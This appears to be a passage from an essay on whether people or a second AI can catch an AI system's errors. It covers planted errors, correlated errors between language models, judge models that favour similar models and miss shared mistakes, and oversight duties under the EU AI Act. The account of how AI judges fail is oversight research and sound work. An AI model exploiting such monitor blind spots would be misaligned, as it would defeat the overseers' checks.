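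The earlier supervisor with a d′ of 2, who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad, caught about 10 of the 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and raised five false alarms. If the organisation adds 1,000 planted errors and the supervisor adjusts to the new error rate of 10%, they catch about 46 of the real errors. They also raise about 178 false alarms on correct outputs and have 10% more outputs to check. The supervisor catches more errors because they are more willing to report them, while their ability to recognise errors stays the same. Wolfe and colleagues found much the same when they inserted bursts of frequent targets into a search task.

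Planted errors help only if supervisors can't tell them from real ones. Wrong labels would be easy to slip into a queue of scans or remote assistance prompts, but making a car ignore a real trailer would be dangerous. Tests of drivers therefore have to use simulators or closed tracks, where people know something may happen.

Planted errors can also give a misleading catch rate. If a supervisor catches 60 out of 100, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. But test designers can plant only errors they have thought of, and a machine's errors on novel input may be different. Errors from past incidents are probably better to plant than invented ones, though they leave out any that nobody noticed.

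### Training people for surprise

Planted failures mainly affect whether a person reports an error, while surprise training is meant to improve what they do next. Landman's small experiment with varied, unannounced problems supports making practice unpredictable rather than repeating one familiar emergency.

In a later simulator study, Landman and colleagues taught 12 pilots a short routine for calming down and taking stock after a surprise, and compared them with 12 others. The trained pilots made better decisions but handled the most urgent actions less well, apparently because the routine got in the way. A remote agent looking at a stationary car might have time for such a routine, but a driver with two seconds to brake does not.

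Experiencing a failure may prepare drivers better than hearing about one. Training on the car's limits made no clear difference to crashes on the Volvo test track, but drivers in other studies took over faster the second time they faced a failure. That gain may fade over months without a failure. None of these studies shows whether better-prepared drivers also brake more often when the car was about to brake on its own.

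### Can a second AI replace the person?

A second AI can check every case much faster than a person and does not get bored, but it may make the same errors as the first. Errors overlapped more between Sonnet and Gemini (φ = 0.60) than between people and a model (φ = 0.41).

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this in language models with an extended version of error consistency. Their measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

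In one study, nine models judged 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher scores to models more like itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

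Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their errors were. If that trend has continued, a second AI is becoming a less independent check on the first, while people are finding the first one's errors harder to spot.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a simpler measure. When two of 71 models were both wrong on a question with four options, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. That is a misclassification agreement of about 0.4. Models from the same company agreed more often, but models from different companies did not always err independently. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same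 answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had disclosed a link between them.

When one model judges another's work, it marks any mistake they share as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge gives no credit for a right answer when its own answer is wrong.

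How much of this overlap is excessive depends on how much we would expect from independent models. Goel, Kim and their colleagues did not adjust for differences in question difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed two large sets of results, including the one with 71 models, using a baseline in which a model's chance of being right depends on both its ability and the question's difficulty. Most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than the baseline predicted.

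That does not prove the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate how hard each question was from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard. OpenAI's models seemed almost uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but correlations appeared once they included other companies' models. In the second set, which had a wider range of developers, models formed clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable baselines, and prove that a flexible enough one can account for any correlation.

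The choice of baseline doesn't affect a supervisor's catch rate, which shared difficulty alone can lower, as in the road example. But the baseline can help identify the likely remedy. If models fail together because some cases are hard for all of them, buying from another developer will help less than choosing an observer who finds different cases hard.

A person whose errors correlate less with the AI's may not be the better checker. Suppose an AI is wrong on 400 of 10,000 cases. The table compares two possible checkers with invented error rates and correlations.

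| Checker | Wrong on | φ with the AI | AI errors caught | Correct answers disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20% of cases | 0.2 | 163 | 1,763 |
| Second AI | 4% of cases | 0.6 | 154 | 154 |

The second AI catches nearly as many errors and disputes far fewer correct answers. Judged on average performance, it could therefore replace a human check where AI is much more accurate than people. The case for keeping the person depends on whether people find the 246 errors that the two AIs share easier to catch, which a test of people's overall accuracy would not show. The studies by Goel, Kim and their colleagues used older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the errors of current pairs of models may overlap more or less.

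### Prompting a model to make different errors

If an AI's errors overlap too much with people's, developers might try instructing it to think differently. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* tested this with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, using people's forecasts of events and of the results of 43 social science experiments. The table gives the correlation between people's forecasting errors and the model's, taking both size and direction into account, under some of the instructions.

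| Instruction to the model | Events | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Correct people's likely errors | 0.995 | 0.18 |
| Argue against the obvious view | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| Depart from its own first reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |

Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task produced a negative correlation between the model's errors and people's. In that case the model's own forecasts became less accurate, but they were slightly more useful when combined with people's because the model made different errors. The combination reduced the average squared error by about 6% compared with people's adjusted forecasts alone, while the reduction without the instruction was about 3%.

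The paper also explains why the sign of the correlation matters when a person does not know how good the AI is, as is usual with novel input. If their errors are negatively correlated and the AI is at least somewhat informative, the person can use its forecasts in a cautious way that is certain to help. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee holds only when the AI's forecasts are good enough, and the person's poor enough, to outweigh the overlap. The paper concludes that developers may have to train models specifically to complement people.

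### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

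These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would include screening software. Cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, so Article 14 does not directly cover the system that mislabels the trailer.

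Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure a catch rate, a false-override rate or the overlap between human and machine errors. Article 15 requires companies to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but this covers the machine, not the person checking it. One could argue that a company cannot know oversight is effective without testing it, and technical standards or regulators might yet require such tests. As written, though, the law does not explicitly stop a company from providing training, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without finding out how many errors its overseers catch.

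The Act comes closest to requiring an independent check in its rules for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But they already know which match the machine proposed, and if the photograph is blurred, they may well make the same mistake as the machine.
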